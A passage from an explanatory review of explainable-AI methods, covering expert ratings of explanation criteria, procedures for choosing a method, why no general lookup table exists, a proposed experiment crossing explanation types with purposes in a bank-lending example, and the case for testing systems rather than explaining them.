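| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Showing how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Completeness mattered much more for an audit than for a single decision. One expert explained that people need it when they want to understand the whole system, which they mostly don't when making one decision. For every use, participants also gave high ratings to explanations that include their limits, such as the conditions under which they hold. Liao and colleagues note that few current methods do this.

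Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between lending, investment, hiring, medical diagnosis and criminal justice, so one guide might cover several industries. However, the survey had only about seven experts per field and could easily have missed real differences.

Liao and colleagues suggest scoring each explanation method on the criteria and weighting the scores by importance. Past cases, for example, are easy to understand but may be incomplete, so they would score higher for decision support than for an audit. But a weighted sum can hide a fatal flaw. The 12 ratings for auditing add up to 43.91, of which faithfulness accounts for only 4.66. If an auditor used the ratings as weights, an explanation that scored zero for faithfulness and full marks on everything else would get 89 per cent of the maximum. It would be better to set a minimum for faithfulness and compare only the methods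 that reach it.

The ratings are also opinions about what would help. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people preferred formats in which they were worse at finding errors, so opinions don't reliably predict results. The six uses leave out contesting a decision, one of the applicant's main purposes.

### Selection procedures

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for choosing an explanation method, designed for data scientists in companies. Researchers fill in an "ID card" for each method, which records what models it works with, what information it produces, whether code is available and how it arrives at its results. The data scientist interviews the stakeholder with a questionnaire and fills in a needs card, which records the stakeholder's background, the information they want and any constraints. An expert then compares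 the cards and documents the choice.

The procedure is better at excluding methods than at ranking those that are left. At the bank, the needs card might describe an applicant who knows nothing about machine learning, wants to know what to change and must not see other customers' data. The expert could then rule out past borrowers' records and descriptions of a network's circuits. Counterfactuals and short attributions would remain, and the expert could not tell from the cards which helps applicants more.

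Vermeire and colleagues deliberately leave stakeholders' needs off the cards that describe explanation methods. "Protects privacy", for example, could mean that an explanation does not disclose the model, certain people's records or certain inputs. A method may protect one of these but not the others, so simply marking it as protecting privacy would be misleading.

Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, offer a quicker route for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Their group, based mainly at the Czech Technical University, reduced a list of 17 properties to six:

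| Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation correctly describes the model's behaviour |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input do not upset the explanation |
| Intuitiveness | Lay people can understand it |
| Verifiability | Experts can compare it with what they already know |
| Actionability | It suggests how to change the model or its output |
| Scalability | A computer can produce it in a practical time, even for large models |

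A flowchart helps the user identify the desiderata from the area of application and the audience. Lending decisions determine who gets access to resources, which leads to verifiability and actionability. An applicant who wants to know how to change the decision needs intuitiveness and actionability. The flowchart always includes faithfulness. The bank would then look for the method that has most of these qualities and works with its model.

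This final step is the weak point because people disagree about which methods have which qualities. Krutský and colleagues illustrate the step with a system that watches students through a camera to detect cheating. They describe counterfactuals as faithful, while Speith rated them low on fidelity. They also call heat maps verifiable, although Adebayo and colleagues showed that a map can look sensible and have little to do with what the network learned. Two people could therefore follow the same arrows and choose different methods.

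The flowchart lists four purposes for an explanation: checking a decision against expertise, learning how to change the decision, checking compliance and improving the model. It does not list contesting a decision as a separate purpose, which is surprising because the flowchart is meant to help put a right to explanation into practice.

### Guides from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) tells designers to decide who needs an explanation, what to explain and how to explain it. It generally recommends global explanations for developers and validators, and local ones for a system's operators and the people it affects. This is a sensible starting point, but a developer investigating one absurd refusal needs a local explanation, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treats other applicants.

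*MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a program that identifies a suitable type of explanation for a user's question and runs a method that produces it. In one example, it classified the question as a request for the reasons behind a decision and extracted short rules from the model. The rules had a fidelity of only 0.4, so choosing the right type of explanation doesn't guarantee a good one.

Other guides help people state what they want before anyone chooses a method. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff and colleagues provide a form for recording which questions a system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "how could I get a different result?", and how reliable the answers are. They applied it to ChatGPT's travel recommendations and found that ChatGPT could answer many types of question, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons.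 A planning program for a service robot kept a reliable log of its reasons, but its developers had to turn the log into explanations by hand. A bank could use the form to write a contract for a lending system.

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed ten rules for writing such requirements and a tool that uses a language model to draft and check the text. Engineers wrote requirements 23.5 per cent faster with the tool. Developers who judged the results found no significant difference in quality.

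The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it takes in | What it recommends | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz | Topic, stakeholder and goal | Any method that furthers the end | Philosophical argument only |
| Suresh and colleagues | Knowledge, goals, objectives and tasks | No particular method | They checked that the categories fit 58 papers |
| Liao and colleagues | The use of the explanation | Which criteria to weigh most | Opinions of 67 people |
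| Vermeire and colleagues | Needs card and ID cards | Whatever an expert judges suitable | Validation with stakeholders was still planned |
| Krutský and colleagues | Area of application and audience | Which of six desiderata to prioritise | One worked example |
| *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* | Questions a system should answer | No particular method | Its developers applied it to six systems |
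| Obaidi and colleagues | A known need for explanation | A clearly written requirement | Six engineers and 18 developers tried or judged the writing |

None of these tests compared people who received the recommended explanation with people who received a different one. The proposals can help a bank reason more carefully, but nobody has shown that they lead to better explanations.

### Why no general table exists

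A table listing the best method for every stakeholder and desideratum would be convenient, but its size would be an obstacle, though not the main one. With Langer and colleagues' 29 desiderata and five classes of stakeholder, and seven families of methods, it would have to cover 1,015 combinations, even without considering context.

Many of the desired properties are too vague to look up in a table. An applicant and a regulator, for example, may mean different things by "fairness". The table would need a row for each meaning, and banks would still disagree about which one applied to them.

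Needs and methods also don't match one to one. A counterfactual can help the applicant contest a decision or plan her next application, while a developer looking for the cause of a gap between men and women may need to run a group test, compute attributions and examine the training data. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) concludes that no method works in all cases. Zhong adds that the choice depends on the available evidence and the consequences of error. A rough attribution may be enough for a developer who will test her suspicion anyway, but not for a court.

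The same information can also suit one reader and not another. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) points out that clinicians want to inspect how each factor contributed to a prediction, while patients need accessible and non-alarming language. A table that recommended "attributions" for a medical prediction would leave out the wording, which matters most to the patient. Needs also change with experience. A loan officer may want a full explanation in her first week and only a warning about unusual cases a year later.

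Finally, the evidence to fill in such a table is missing. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent included a user study. These figures are approximate, as the language model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of 25 sampled answers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a similar result from a review of 381 papers, only 5 per cent of which explicitly focused on deeper evaluation.

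Many existing user studies compare an explanation only with no explanation. Suppose one team finds that attributions make loan officers' decisions three percentage points more accurate, and another finds that counterfactuals help applicants answer five per cent more questions correctly. Nobody could conclude from this that counterfactuals are better, because the people and the tasks were different. Even a bank that copied the first team's task exactly would learn only that attributions work better than no explanation.

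Practitioners therefore choose on other grounds. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. About 53 per cent chose one because it was easy to use or well documented, 47 per cent because it was popular and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Those who used attributions together named 16 techniques. Most respondents said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

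### An experiment that could fill in part of the table

Some researchers compare explanations directly. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people looked for faults in a simulated driving agent. Some could search for particular kinds of behaviour, and others saw a fixed summary. Both tools showed videos, which made the comparison fairer. But comparing tools for one purpose cannot show which would be better for another.

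To find that out, researchers would have to cross types of explanation with purposes. They could use the lending model, whose correct answers they can calculate, and randomly assign people to one of five conditions: no explanation, an attribution, a counterfactual, similar past cases, or the model's error rates for similar applicants. Each participant would also get one of three purposes. For each purpose, the researchers would measure the information, the understanding and the outcome separately:

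| Purpose | Information | Understanding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a refusal based on a false record | Does the explanation mention the false entry and its effect? | Can she predict the decision without that entry? | Does she dispute the right entry? |
| Getting approved next time | Would the suggested change really be enough? | Can she tell which of several other changes would be enough? | Does she choose a plan that leads to approval? |
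| Deciding whether to follow the model | Does the explanation reveal what the advice rests on? | Can the loan officer predict the advice for a changed application? | Does she follow right advice and reject wrong advice? |

The separate measures would show where an explanation failed. If the attribution includes the false payment and people can predict its effect but still don't dispute the payment, they may not know they are allowed to. The bank should keep the attribution and add a sentence about their rights. If people cannot predict the effect, the bank should change the explanation.

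The most informative result would be a ranking of methods that changes with the purpose. If counterfactuals came first for all three purposes, the bank could use them for everybody, but if they came first for getting approved and last for contesting, it would need to know the purpose before choosing. The presentation would have to be similar across conditions. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, used four methods and chose a presentation format for each. That is reasonable for collecting expert opinions, but in a comparison of methods it would be unclear whether the content or the format had made the difference.

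Before recruiting anyone, researchers should also check whether explanations could make a difference to the outcome. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to calculate this for decisions. Suppose the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan, loses 3 from a default and gets nothing from a refusal. If 80 per cent of applicants would repay, approving everyone yields

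0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 units per applicant.

Now suppose that the information in the applications divides people into two equal groups, of whom 95 and 65 per cent would repay. An ideal loan officer would approve only the first group:

0.5 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3) = 0.4 units per applicant.

Using the applications perfectly is therefore worth at most 0.2 units per applicant. If officers already achieve 0.35 without explanations, only 0.05 is left to gain. A study that found no improvement would be weak evidence about the explanation, because so little improvement was possible. Guo and colleagues measure the total possible gain, the part people don't already achieve, and the improvement an explanation causes in an experiment.

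Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has all the data gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from data she already has. Explanations can help real people only because people don't use the data perfectly. In a demonstration on biopsy decisions, similar and contrasting past cases conveyed more about whether a patient was ill than LIME or SHAP did. Guo and colleagues caution that such a ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. Their approach also needs a decision with a right answer, so it would suit the loan officer better than an applicant who just wants to know the reason for a decision.

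To detect reliably that one explanation raises success from 50 to 60 per cent, the full experiment would need nearly 400 people per group, or almost 6,000 for all 15 groups. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent would take only about 1,400 people in total. Either way, the results would cover only three purposes and one simple model. Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving each person several cases, but loan officers who take part would still be hard to find.

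### Testing the system instead of explaining it

Error rates belong among the five conditions in this experiment, even though they don't explain the model, because a tested system may serve many purposes better than an explained one. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although it is still uncertain why it works. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. London thinks people should likewise judge medical AI mainly by careful tests of its accuracy and reliability.

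Krishnan similarly argues, according to Buchholz, that explainability is a means to more fundamental goals and that researchers should consider other ways to reach them. If the bank wants to know whether a new model predicts defaults better than the old one, it can run both on past loans and count the errors, which answers the question more directly than any explanation would. The clinicians in Nyrup and Robinson's sepsis example also wanted to know how the tool's makers had validated it.

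The user studies strengthen this view, since explanations often made people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. Anyone choosing a model, comparing groups or deciding how far to rely on a system in general should first test its results, including counting its errors, before turning to explanations.

But tests cover only the kinds of cases that someone included. Krutský and colleagues argue that nobody can define and test for every risk in advance, so people must keep monitoring a system in use and need explanations to do so. Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 past loans, of which only 12 went to people who find work through apps and have no fixed employer. If the model was wrong about three of the 12, its true error rate for such people could be from about 5 to 57 per cent. A loan officer would learn almost nothing from the overall figure about the next applicant of this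 kind. An explanation that cites "0 years in current job" could alert her that the model treats steady app-based work as unemployment.

This only works if the officer notices the problem, and the experiments on reliance give little reason to assume she will. The bank can also catch some unforeseen failures without explanations, for example by tracking defaults and complaints for new kinds of customers. But an explanation can raise a suspicion after a single case, while tracking outcomes requires many cases. The bank should then test the suspicion by changing the entry in other applications.

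Tests also cannot show an individual why a model decided against her. If 95 per cent of a bank's refusals are justified, five of every 100 refused applicants have a legitimate grievance, but no applicant can tell from that figure whether she is one of the five. London's comparison with drugs fits her situation poorly. A patient can weigh a drug's success rate before agreeing to take it, whereas the applicant did not choose the model and wants to respond to its decision about her. Suresh and colleagues cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who holds that respect for people's autonomy requires explaining decisions that affect them.

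Krishnan could reply that contesting a decision is also a goal people can reach by other means. The bank could show every refused applicant the data it holds about her and have an officer who has not seen the score reassess her application. This would probably correct a false payment record more reliably than an attribution would. But it would not reveal that her birthplace had counted against her in the model's score, or tell her what to change before she applies again. For those purposes she needs some account of how the model scored her application, and the bank has to test which account she can use.
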